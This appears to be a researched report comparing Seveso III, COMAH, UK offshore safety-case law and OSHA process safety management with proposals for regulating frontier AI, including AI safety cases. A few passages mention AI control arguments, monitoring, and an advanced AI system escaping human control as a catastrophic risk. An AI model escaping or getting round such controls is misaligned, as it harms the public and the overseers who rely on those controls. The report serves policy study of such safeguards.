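# Major-hazard and offshore safety regimes as models for AI regulation

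## What do the Seveso, offshore safety-case and process-safety regimes require?

A major-hazard regime is a body of law for sites where a single accident could kill many people, such as chemical works, fuel depots and offshore oil platforms. It goes further than ordinary workplace safety law by requiring operators to show in advance that they have the danger under control. The best-known examples are the European Union's Seveso directives for sites that hold dangerous chemicals, the safety-case regulations for offshore installations in British waters, and the process safety management standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), though the US standard fits this description only loosely.

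Since about 2022, writers on AI governance have cited these rules as models for regulating frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems of their time. Their proposals most often borrow the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case differs from a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks across all its frontier models. Writers who propose safety cases for AI usually name nuclear power, aviation or defence first and mention offshore oil or chemicals in passing.

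Much of the vocabulary comes from British safety law. The duty holder is the person or company legally required to control the hazard. Goal-setting regulation states the required outcome and lets the duty holder choose the method, whereas a prescriptive rule fixes the method. For example, a prescriptive rule might specify the thickness of a fire wall on an offshore platform. A goal-setting rule would require a refuge where the crew can survive a fire until they escape, and the company would have to work out what kind of wall the refuge needs.

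British safety law requires the duty holder to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means cutting the risk until the cost of a further cut would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that goes back to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Because the disproportion must be gross, ALARP may require a measure that costs £2 million and brings £1 million of expected benefit, which an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject.

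### Chemical sites: Seveso III and COMAH

In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, a town north of Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding area. The European Community responded in 1982 with a directive on major industrial accidents, which it replaced in 1996. The current version, known as Seveso III, is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), which member states have had to apply since 1 June 2015. The European Commission says it has tighter provisions than its predecessors on public information and participation, land-use planning and access to justice, and stricter inspection standards.

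Great Britain applies the same scheme through *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, or COMAH. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, notes in *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* that COMAH covers everything in Seveso III except land-use planning, which falls under planning legislation. HSE enforces COMAH jointly with the environment agency for England, Scotland or Wales. The Office for Nuclear Regulation takes HSE's place on nuclear sites.

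Whether a site falls under the rules depends on how much dangerous material it holds, or is likely to hold, at any one time. The first annex to the European Union directive gives two quantities in tonnes for most substances and hazard categories. A site that reaches the smaller quantity is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the larger is upper-tier. The thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, 0.3 and 0.75 tonnes for phosgene, and 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes for petrol and similar fuels. Where a site holds several substances, each below its own threshold, the operator adds up the fractions:

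q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity present and Q the threshold for that substance. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine (thresholds 10 and 25) and 30 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia (thresholds 50 and 200) scores 6/10 + 30/50 = 1.2 against the lower thresholds and 6/25 + 30/200 = 0.39 against the upper ones, so it is lower-tier. The operator does the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and a result of 1 or more for any one of them is enough to meet the test. The test requires only a stock list and a table of thresholds, not a prediction of accidents. The European Commission may propose legislation to exclude a substance if it finds that the substance cannot in practice cause a major accident, even under foreseeable abnormal conditions.

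Operators in both tiers must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to prove to the authority at any time that they have done so. British inspectors use the ALARP test to judge which measures are necessary. Operators must also send the authority a notification that identifies the site, the person in charge, the substances and their quantities, the activity, and anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. Under COMAH, the operator of a new site must notify the authority before construction, and again before operation if anything has changed. Each operator must have a written major-accident prevention policy that states the company's aims, its management's responsibilities and its commitment to keep improving control of the hazards. The operator must review the policy at least every five years and carry it out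 through a safety management system.

Only upper-tier operators owe the authority a safety report, the document in which they demonstrate that they have identified and controlled the major-accident hazards. Article 10 of the European Union directive lists what the report is for. The operator uses it to demonstrate:

- that the prevention policy and the safety management system are in effect
- that it has identified the possible accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures against them
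- that design, construction, operation and maintenance are adequately safe and reliable
- that an internal emergency plan exists

The report must also give the authorities enough information to plan for off-site emergencies and decide what may be built nearby. The operator of a new site must send the report to the authority a reasonable time before construction or operation starts. Operators must review the report at least every five years, after a major accident on the site, and whenever new facts or technical knowledge justify it. Before making a modification that significantly affects major-accident hazards, the operator must review the report and tell the authority about any update.

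The authority examines the safety report and gives the operator its conclusions before construction or operation begins, but it does not formally accept or approve the report. Its strongest power is to prohibit the use of a site or part of one. Member states must do so where the operator's preventive measures are seriously deficient, and may do so where the operator has failed to submit the required documents on time. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* give the British authority both functions, examination in regulation 22 and prohibition in regulation 23. An operator with a mediocre report may therefore start up unless the authority finds its measures bad enough to prohibit operation.

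Upper-tier sites need two emergency plans. The operator writes the internal plan in consultation with the site's workers, including long-term subcontractors. Public authorities write the external plan within two years of receiving the operator's information, after giving the public concerned an early opportunity to comment. Both plans must be reviewed and tested at least every three years. The authority may waive the external plan if the safety report supports doing so, but it must give reasons.

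Under the European Union directive, anyone whom an accident at an upper-tier site could affect must receive clear information, without having to ask, on the safety measures and on what to do in an accident. This information must also go to schools, hospitals and neighbouring sites, and everyone must receive it at least every five years. The public can also request the safety report and the inventory of substances. Where commercial or security reasons justify withholding parts, the operator supplies an edited version, which may be a non-technical summary but must still describe the hazards and their possible effects.

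Authorities must inspect sites whether or not the operator has submitted its reports. They must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, unless they have drawn up an inspection programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. Inspectors check, among other things, whether the safety report matches conditions at the site. They give the operator their conclusions within four months, and if they find an important breach, they inspect again within six months. After a major accident, the operator informs the authority as soon as practicable and reports the circumstances, the substances involved, the emergency measures and the steps it will take to prevent a repetition. The member state reports the accident to the European Commission within a year, and the Commission keeps a database of accidents, causes and lessons for all the authorities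 to use.

### Offshore installations: Piper Alpha and the safety case

Seveso III does not cover offshore oil and gas, where the rules grew out of a different disaster. On the evening of 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a production platform that Occidental Petroleum operated in the British North Sea. The probable cause was that the night shift started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas pipelines from neighbouring platforms then ruptured and fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

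Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990 with 106 recommendations. The government accepted all of them. He recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, that regulations set goals instead of prescribing detailed measures, and that a single regulator oversee offshore safety. HSE took over responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also licensed oil production.

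Cullen took the central idea of the offshore regime from onshore law. Since 1984 the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations (CIMAH), which implemented the first Seveso directive in Great Britain, had required operators of the most hazardous chemical sites to send HSE a written safety report. The offshore regime would be stricter. HSE received and examined CIMAH reports, but offshore operators would need HSE to accept theirs. The idea was fairly easy to transfer because both industries process flammable hydrocarbons in pipes and vessels, engineers already knew how such equipment fails, and one regulator would now oversee both.

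The first Safety Case Regulations followed in 1992. The 2005 version replaced the routine resubmission of each case every three years with a thorough review at least every five years. The current version, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, implemented Directive 2013/30/EU, which the European Union adopted after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico. The directive's term for the safety case is "report on major hazards", and it too makes operation conditional on the authority's acceptance and requires independent verification. It also added environmental damage to the definition of a major accident.

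Regulation 4 of the 2015 Regulations keeps the 2005 Regulations in force for some cases, chiefly installations in internal waters such as estuaries, although Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* describes the 2005 Regulations as revoked. The current version of the 2015 Regulations, dated from 6 April 2026, also covers installations for carbon storage and hydrogen production.

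The 2015 Regulations define a safety case as a document containing certain particulars. Unlike the engineering definition, this one does not use the word "argument", but regulation 16 in effect requires one. The particulars must be sufficient "to demonstrate" that the management system will ensure compliance with the law and satisfactory control of contractors; that there are adequate arrangements for audit; that the duty holder has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident; and that it has evaluated the risks and taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them. ALARP applies mostly through the wider health and safety law that the duty holder must show it complies with.

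### One platform's case, step by step

For a new oil production platform, the licensee (the company with the right to extract the oil) must first make sure that the operator it appoints is capable of the job. The operator is the duty holder (for a mobile drilling rig, which is a "non-production installation", it is the owner). Before the design is final, the operator sends the authority a design notification, which sets out the chosen concept, the alternatives it considered and how the design will reduce major-accident risk to the lowest reasonably practicable level. The operator must send it early enough to act on any comments the authority makes within three months. The authority, which for oil and gas is HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly, must reply with comments or state that it has none.

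Before it completes the design, the operator also sets up a verification scheme. An independent and competent person, the verifier, examines the platform's "safety and environmental-critical elements". These are parts of the platform, including computer programs, whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or which are meant to prevent one or limit its effects. The verifier examines designs, tests equipment, checks work in progress and reports to the operator. The operator must record what it did in response and any reservation the verifier expressed about the scheme.

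Verifiers may not examine anything they have been responsible for, and they must be independent enough of the management concerned to stay objective. The operator still selects the verifier. The verifier checks only whether critical equipment is suitable and in good condition, while the authority decides whether the safety case as a whole is convincing.

The operator then writes the case. Schedule 6 of the 2015 Regulations lists what it must contain, including the maximum number of people on board, the layout of the plant, well control, fire prevention, the temporary refuge and the means of evacuation. The operator adds its corporate major accident prevention policy and a description of its safety and environmental management system. It must also summarise how workers took part, including how it consulted the installation's safety representatives. Workers have a right to this consultation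 but cannot veto the case.

The operator sends the safety case to the authority at least six months before operation starts, or three months for a drilling rig. The operator includes a statement, made after considering the verifier's reports, that the list of critical elements and their maintenance scheme are or will be suitable. The authority assesses the case and can ask for further information or changes before accepting or refusing it. The operator may not run the platform without acceptance. It can appeal a refusal to the Secretary of State, but the refusal stands during the appeal.

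Once the safety case is accepted, the operator must follow its procedures wherever they affect health, safety or the environment. A breach is a criminal offence with a maximum penalty of two years' imprisonment. The operator has a defence if following the procedure would have made people less safe and there was no time to revise the case. If an activity significantly raises the risk of a major accident, the operator must reduce that risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, suspending the activity if necessary, and notify the authority within 24 hours of taking these measures.

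The operator must also keep the safety case up to date. It reviews the case thoroughly within five years of acceptance and at least every five years after that, and sends the authority a summary of each review. A material change to the case, such as a move to a new location, takes effect only once the authority has accepted the revision, which the operator normally submits three months ahead. Dismantling the platform also requires an accepted revision. The authority can direct the operator to revise the case, giving reasons. If it finds the resulting revision unacceptable, it may suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating. Separately, the authority can prohibit operation whenever it considers the proposed measures insufficient.

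The operator has duties beyond the safety case. It must report any major accident, or immediate risk of one, without delay. It must maintain emergency response arrangements in line with national plans, and tell employees and contractors how to report safety concerns to the authority in confidence. If the authority asks, a UK-registered company must also report on major accidents at its operations abroad.

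### The United States: process safety management

Process safety management (PSM) covers the management duties that prevent releases of dangerous chemicals. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. The following year Congress told OSHA to write a chemical process safety standard. OSHA published the final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), on 24 February 1992. Its stated aim is to protect employees by preventing chemical accidents or minimising their consequences. The rule is now section 1910.119 of Title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR).

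Like Seveso, PSM starts from quantities. It applies to a process that involves a listed chemical at or above a set amount, for instance 1,500 pounds (about 0.7 tonnes) of chlorine, or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, with some exemptions. The employer then has to satisfy 14 elements:

1. Employee participation: consult workers on the hazard analyses and give them access to the results.
2. Process safety information: compile written data on the chemicals, technology and equipment.
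3. Process hazard analysis: have a team identify what could go wrong, by a recognised method, and update the analysis at least every five years.
4. Operating procedures: write them down and certify each year that they are current.
5. Training: train operators at the start and refresh the training at least every three years.
6. Contractors: choose them with regard to their safety record and inform them of the hazards.
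7. Pre-startup safety review: check new and significantly modified facilities before chemicals go in.
8. Mechanical integrity: inspect, test and maintain critical equipment.
9. Hot work permit: control welding and other spark-producing work near the process.
10. Management of change: assess every change other than a like-for-like replacement before making it.
11. Incident investigation: begin within 48 hours of a catastrophic release, or of an incident that could reasonably have led to one.
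12. Emergency planning and response: keep an emergency action plan for the plant.
13. Compliance audits: audit the whole programme at least every three years.
14. Trade secrets: give the people who do this work the information they need, even where it is confidential.

Most of these subjects also appear in a European safety report or an offshore safety case, but PSM does not require a single document that uses them to argue that the plant is safe enough. An American employer complies by carrying out the 14 elements properly and keeping the records. It need not argue that together they are sufficient, and the standard has no ALARP test for judging such an argument. PSM is partly goal-setting, because some elements leave the choice of method largely to the employer, but its goals concern the management programme rather than the overall level of risk.

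The employer does not send its PSM documents to OSHA for approval either. Inspectors may read them on a visit, or after an accident, and cite the employer for violations. The closest thing to a gate is the pre-startup review, which the employer carries out on itself. (The US Environmental Protection Agency runs a companion programme for risks to the public, under which companies do file a risk management plan, though they need no acceptance before they operate.)

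### Ten features for comparison

An AI proposal can copy one part of these regimes without the rest, so two proposals that both use the term "safety case" may have borrowed very different requirements. A document that a regulator must accept before operation has a different legal effect from one that the regulator only examines, or one that the company keeps on file until an inspector asks for it. The table gives the legal position on ten features that can be used to judge what a proposal has borrowed.

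| Feature | Seveso III and COMAH | UK offshore regulations (2015) | OSHA process safety management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tonnes of listed substances on site, in two tiers | Any production or non-production installation in scope | Threshold quantity of a listed or flammable chemical in a process |
| Duty holder | Operator of the site | Operator of a production installation; owner of a non-production one | Employer |
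| Demonstration before operation | Safety report, upper tier only, a reasonable time before construction or operation | Safety case, six months before operation (three for non-production installations) | None to the authority; internal pre-startup review |
| Regulator's decision | Examines the report and communicates conclusions; prohibits use if measures are seriously deficient | Accepts or refuses the case; no operation without acceptance | No decision on the documents; inspection and citation |
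| Verification | No independent verifier; inspectors compare the report with the site | Independent verifier, selected by the duty holder, for critical elements | Employer's own audit every three years |
| Workforce role | Consultation on the internal emergency plan | Consultation of safety representatives, with a summary in the case | Written participation plan; consultation on hazard analyses |
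| Emergency planning | Internal and external plans for upper-tier sites, tested at least every three years | Response, refuge and evacuation arrangements consistent with national plans | Emergency action plan for the plant |
| Revision | Every five years, after a major accident, and before significant modifications | Review every five years; acceptance needed for material changes | Hazard analysis update every five years; management of change |
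| Inspection | Yearly (upper tier) or three-yearly (lower tier), unless a hazard-based programme differs | General powers under the 1974 health and safety act; no fixed interval | General OSHA powers; no fixed interval |
| Accident reporting | Operator to authority as soon as practicable; state to European Commission within a year | Without delay, including an immediate risk of a major accident | Internal investigation within 48 hours; deaths to OSHA within eight hours under a separate rule |

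## Which AI proposals invoke these regimes, and how directly?

Few AI proposals refer to chemical or offshore safety law, and most of those that do mention it only briefly. Published proposals fall into four groups: those that model a whole AI regime on a major-hazard regime, those that cite one as a precedent among several, those that borrow only a tool such as ALARP, and those that propose similar rules without citing any such regime.

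No known proposal models a whole AI regime on these laws. This finding is based on the titles and extracts returned by four English-language searches of arXiv, an open repository of research papers. The search terms covered Seveso and major accident hazards; process safety management; the offshore safety case and Piper Alpha; and the Deepwater Horizon and Bhopal disasters. The searches did not cover COMAH by name, the news or the wider web, or anything in French, Italian, German or Norwegian, so they could have missed such a proposal.

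### Chemicals and offshore oil as one precedent among several

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) refers to these regimes most directly. It lists onshore and offshore petrochemicals, nuclear power and rail as industries in which a regulator must approve a safety case before licensing a company to build or operate a facility. For the petrochemical examples, it cites two British legal texts from 2015, the year of both COMAH and the current offshore regulations.

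Their description broadly fits offshore platforms but not chemical sites, where the authority examines the safety report without approving it.

Other authors cite the disasters but not the laws. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list Bhopal, the Indian city where a chemical leak killed thousands of people in 1984, alongside Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the *Challenger* space shuttle. They argue that AI developers concentrate on making components reliable and overlook risks from the whole system, including the organisation that runs it. Their lessons concern how organisations perceive and communicate risk, how engineers trace requirements and responsibilities, and how social dynamics affect safety. These lessons could support a major-hazard regime for AI, but they are not a proposal for one.

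*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions Bhopal as one of the disasters that the sociologist Charles Perrow considered in the 1999 edition of his book on accidents. It also suggests learning from institutions with strong safety records in hazardous industries.

*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) is about the use of AI inside nuclear facilities, not nuclear law as a model for AI. It briefly mentions oil and gas among the industries with high hazards and strict regulation. It lists nuclear power, cars and aviation as industries that use safety cases, but leaves out offshore oil.

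### Tools without the regime

Authors have borrowed individual tools more often than legal structures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) has a visible link to chemical safety, because its list of abbreviations includes ALARP, HSE and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body. It also lists nuclear, aviation, shipping and space agencies, so chemical safety is one source among many. ALARP is weak evidence that the paper drew on major-hazard law, since the test comes from a coal-mining case and applies across British workplace safety.

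Other work on AI risk draws mainly on other industries. Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk-assessment techniques in 2023 that AI developers could use. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they drew on industries including finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) cites American guidance from 1988 on analysing aircraft systems. It also cites guidance for nuclear power plants on probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely different combinations of failures are to cause an accident.

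The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, cites Koessler and Schuett's review, a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues on safety cases for AI, Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a textbook on system safety engineering, and a history of safety science. These works cover safety methods that engineers use in many industries, and none is a study of Seveso or offshore law.

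AI companies' borrowing from these regimes is harder to trace. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a comparison by the Oxford AI Governance Institute, which found that the companies' safety frameworks generally do not refer to the wider literature on risk management. So if a framework contains a method that chemical engineers also use, readers will seldom be able to tell from the document where the company got it.

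### Similar rules with other precedents

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed rules that resemble a major-hazard regime at several points. The 24 contributors came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not all of them endorsed every claim. They start from three problems:

- Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not detect them before release.
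- Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use.
- Models spread quickly. In early 2023, for instance, users posted Meta's LLaMA model on several websites within about a week of its restricted release.

They proposed a process for writing safety standards, powers for regulators to obtain information, and ways to make companies comply. They considered voluntary certification, fines by a supervisory authority and, as the strictest option, a licence. A licence could cover wide deployment of a model, its development, or both. The table compares their proposals with the nearest equivalents in major-hazard law.

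| Feature | Anderljung and colleagues | Nearest major-hazard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models that could have dangerous capabilities; very large training runs, perhaps above 10²⁶ operations, as an initial marker | Seveso thresholds in tonnes |
| Permission | Licence to deploy widely, and possibly to develop | Acceptance of an offshore safety case |
| What the company must show | Compliance with specified safety standards | Offshore: that it has identified the hazards and controls the risks |
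| Outside scrutiny | External experts examine the model | Offshore: independent verifier for critical elements |
| Revision | New risk assessment after significant discoveries about capabilities | Seveso: review when new facts or knowledge justify it |
| Inspection | Site investigations and audits | Seveso: regular inspections |
| Accident reporting | Possible duty to report accidents above a set severity | Duty to report major accidents |
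| Workforce | Protection for whistleblowers | Offshore: confidential reporting and consultation of safety representatives |

The trigger and the required demonstration differ more than the table shows. A Seveso threshold is based on the amount of the dangerous substance itself, whereas the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that better data or algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computation, and that their definition is not precise enough for a law. Their deployment licence would also depend on meeting standards others had written, while an offshore operator must make its own case that its measures are sufficient.

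The four proposed minimum standards are risk assessment, external scrutiny, rules that tie deployment to the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. They do not include an emergency plan or consultation of workers.

Anderljung and colleagues cite air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents for licensing. Their precedents for requiring permission at the development stage are experimental aircraft and the US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories in that programme register with the government, follow handling rules, and undergo security checks and inspections. Anderljung and colleagues want controls this early because thieves could steal a model before its release, and because companies often use models internally before deploying them widely. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities,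 and warn that it could overburden developers of the systems that existed in 2023.

Since many industries license dangerous activities, the resemblance to offshore law does not show that the authors had it in mind.

### What comparative studies chose instead

Researchers who compared AI with other regulated industries mostly chose nuclear power, aviation, medicine and finance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing *Mission critical* (2023) covers medicines, food, financial services, transport, energy (gas, electricity and nuclear power) and communications. The institute chose these sectors because other essential parts of the economy depend on them, as they may come to depend on AI. By that criterion, a sector's importance to daily life matters more than the severity of its worst accident.

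The briefing divides the harms of AI into four types and pairs each with an example from another industry. Radiation limits for nuclear workers illustrate the control of harm in the supply chain. The evidence that drug companies must submit before selling a medicine is the example for accidents, though a chemical release would have illustrated accidental harm equally well. Banks' checks against money laundering are the example for misuse, and the energy regulator's schemes to cut greenhouse gas emissions are the example for harm to society as a whole.

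All the regimes in the briefing are based on statute, and the institute found that none relies on voluntary standards alone. It also compared the 2022 resources of seven British regulators. The Office for Nuclear Regulation had revenue or spending of about £90 million and 671 staff, and the Civil Aviation Authority had about £140 million and 1,270 staff. By contrast, the government had committed £100 million over 18 months to its Frontier AI Taskforce. HSE, which regulates chemical sites and offshore platforms, is not one of the seven.

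Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, tried to make the choice of precedent more systematic. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, and observed that researchers had mostly picked earlier case studies by intuition. They scored US federal agencies on five measures:

1. Intensiveness: how many words in an agency's regulations signal a legal restriction.
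2. Expertise: the share of its staff with a doctorate.
3. Enforcement: the size and number of its large fines against major companies since 2000.
4. Risk assessment: how often related terms appear in its regulations.
5. Uncertainty assessment: how often terms about assessing uncertainty appear there.

The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest, at 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Federal Reserve was second at 0.54, and the average was 0.03. The list of high-scoring agencies also includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, but not OSHA or the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore drilling in US federal waters. The regulation listed for the Environmental Protection Agency concerns hazardous air pollutants, not its programme on chemical accidents.

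This result is weak evidence against chemical and offshore law as precedents, for three reasons. First, the search covered only US agencies, so Seveso and the British regimes could not appear. Anderson-Samways and colleagues chose US precedents because these seemed most relevant to the leading AI companies, but they would ideally have covered Britain and the European Union too. Second, they planned a sixth measure, for attention to the rare but very severe risks that major-hazard regimes exist to control, and dropped it when they could not obtain valid results. Third, a count of restrictive words favours long, prescriptive codes over goal-setting rules. Anderson-Samways and colleagues offered the scores as suggestions for further study, not as a ranking of regulatory models.

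IAPS researchers have also studied one of these precedents, the Federal Select Agent Program, in detail. The web page for *AI-Relevant Regulatory Precedents* lists their case study of the program and its lessons for AI, *Catching Bugs*.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, chose nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity. They gave three reasons for the selection: these fields can produce catastrophic harm, they involve complex technology that requires specialist knowledge, and they have to balance innovation with safety. Each field also answers a particular question about liability:

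- Nuclear energy shows how to govern rare but catastrophic risks.
- Aviation software shows how documentation and outside validation can make complex automated systems safer.
- Healthcare shows how hard it is to assign blame when a human and an AI system reach a decision together.
- Cybersecurity deals with deliberate attackers and gives developers a duty to repair weaknesses after release.

Kierans and colleagues regard nuclear energy as the closest parallel, because a reactor accident, like an advanced AI system escaping human control, could cause more damage than any company could pay for. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for such accidents. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which a federal body would certify companies' safety practices and the prospect of limited liability would encourage companies to adopt them. They also cite Fukushima as a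 warning, because regulators and operators there followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts.

Nuclear energy is on the list because it meets their three criteria. Chemical plants and offshore platforms would also meet them, so the criteria don't explain why these two are missing.

The nuclear comparison has its own literature, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews. Hatz searched two academic databases, arXiv and the web for English-language work, and followed up the references. She kept 43 works that dealt mainly with AI risk or governance, engaged with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. She sorted them into four subjects: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

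Hatz says the comparison is popular because of three similarities. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, both could harm a whole society, and competition over AI resembles the US-Soviet arms race. These similarities concern weapons and relations between states more than the safe running of a power station. Chemical and offshore law offers a more direct alternative for domestic safety regulation than for her other three subjects.

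Critics of the comparison object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, that its development is fast and uncertain, and that experts disagree about its risks. They also object that private companies play a large part in developing it. That objection would be weaker against a comparison with chemicals or oil, where private companies run many of the sites.

In reply, Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ. Some authors borrow concepts from nuclear history. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined ideas from arms races and patent races to model competition over AI. Others look for warnings, as Boudreaux and colleagues did in studying the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They concluded that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would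 likewise distrust an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead. History can also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for instance, revived a plan from the 1940s for international control of a dangerous technology.

The same defence could cover lessons from Seveso or Piper Alpha. It does not cover copying a rule outright, which Hatz accepts would require the two fields to be more alike. An example of such copying would be a law that made AI developers wait for a regulator to accept their safety case, as offshore operators must.

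## How was the safety case carried over to frontier AI?

AI researchers took the safety case mainly from general writing about the method, in which offshore oil is one example among many. According to Buhl and colleagues, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport once demonstrated safety by following design rules for their equipment. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to assess their systems comprehensively, and the safety case emerged as an alternative. It later spread to defence, aerospace, software and self-driving cars.

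Buhl and colleagues took their definition of a safety case from a 2007 standard of the UK Ministry of Defence, which is a customer and requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires. The definition covers the argument, the evidence and the setting, but not a regulator's decision. In offshore law, the *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* defined a "current safety case" as one that HSE had accepted, and *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* keep that test. A researcher who starts from the defence definition can therefore describe a complete safety case without saying who must accept it.

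### The proposals of 2024

In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out in *Safety Cases* how an AI developer could write a safety case. They thought earlier proposals were too vague about what counted as evidence of safety. Anderljung and colleagues, for instance, had asked only that safety assessments draw on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability.

For the use of safety cases in other fields, Clymer and colleagues relied on a 2016 review by Sujan and colleagues, which covered six British industries and asked whether healthcare providers should follow them. They modelled their procedure on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and trace the consequences. It has six steps:

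1. Define the whole system, including the models, other software and people, and the setting in which it will operate.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model.
4. Divide the system into smaller subsystems.
5. Assess whether any subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. Assess whether subsystems could cause one by interacting.

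*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the burden of proof, which it would place on developers. Regulators would name categories of risk and set a limit for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. It does not state a period, so it is unclear whether a limit applies per year, per model or in total.

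Wasil and colleagues drew on US nuclear regulation, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and guidance on safety culture at nuclear sites, but not on offshore law. They would accept technical evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training. They would also ask for evidence about the company, including its information security, safety culture and ability to respond to emergencies.

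Buhl and colleagues followed in October 2024. Besides the defence standard, they used Sujan's review, a review by the Health Foundation and a 2017 handbook chapter on safety cases by Tim Kelly. Their main addition was to argue in detail for using safety cases in regulation.

The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that became the AI Security Institute in 2025, was developing the method at the same time. Geoffrey Irving published an account of its safety-case work in 2024. That November, four of the institute's researchers, including Irving, and three from the Centre for the Governance of AI produced a detailed example for cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The paper lists offshore development among the sectors that use safety cases, but takes much of its structure from templates Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for autonomous vehicles.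 The institute also issued a template for inability arguments, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites alongside a 2025 paper Irving co-wrote, *Safety cases: A scalable approach to frontier AI safety*.

### What an AI safety case contains

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

A safety case's scope describes the system and the conditions under which the case holds. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, a developer offers a trillion-parameter model to anyone with a free online account, while an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected violations to staff. The case allows for some further training and a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. If the model exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new case. Users can put a general-purpose model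 to almost any use, whereas an oil platform has a fixed set of functions. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can assess every possible risk scenario individually, and that developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead of general release.

A safety case's objectives define what counts as "safe enough". An objective can be a limit on the probability of serious harm, or a comparison, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver. Early AI safety cases may have to use a substitute objective, such as keeping the model below a certain level of capability. In a regulatory scheme, regulators typically set the objectives. If developers choose their own, reviewers also have to assess that choice.

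The arguments break each objective into smaller claims and explain why the objective is met if those claims are true. The smallest claims are supported by evidence, which may consist of test results, forecasts, mathematical proofs, expert judgements or company records. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to check some of this evidence themselves, for example by repeating selected tests. The reviewer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe.

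This last requirement distinguishes a safety case from a record of compliance with the developer's safety framework. Suppose the framework requires extra protection once a model reaches a certain capability threshold. A developer could comply by showing that its new model falls below the threshold, but a safety case would also have to explain why models below it are safe enough to release.

### The inability argument

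Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments that a developer could use:

- Inability: the system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- Control: the system might cause the harm if unrestricted, but the developer's measures prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

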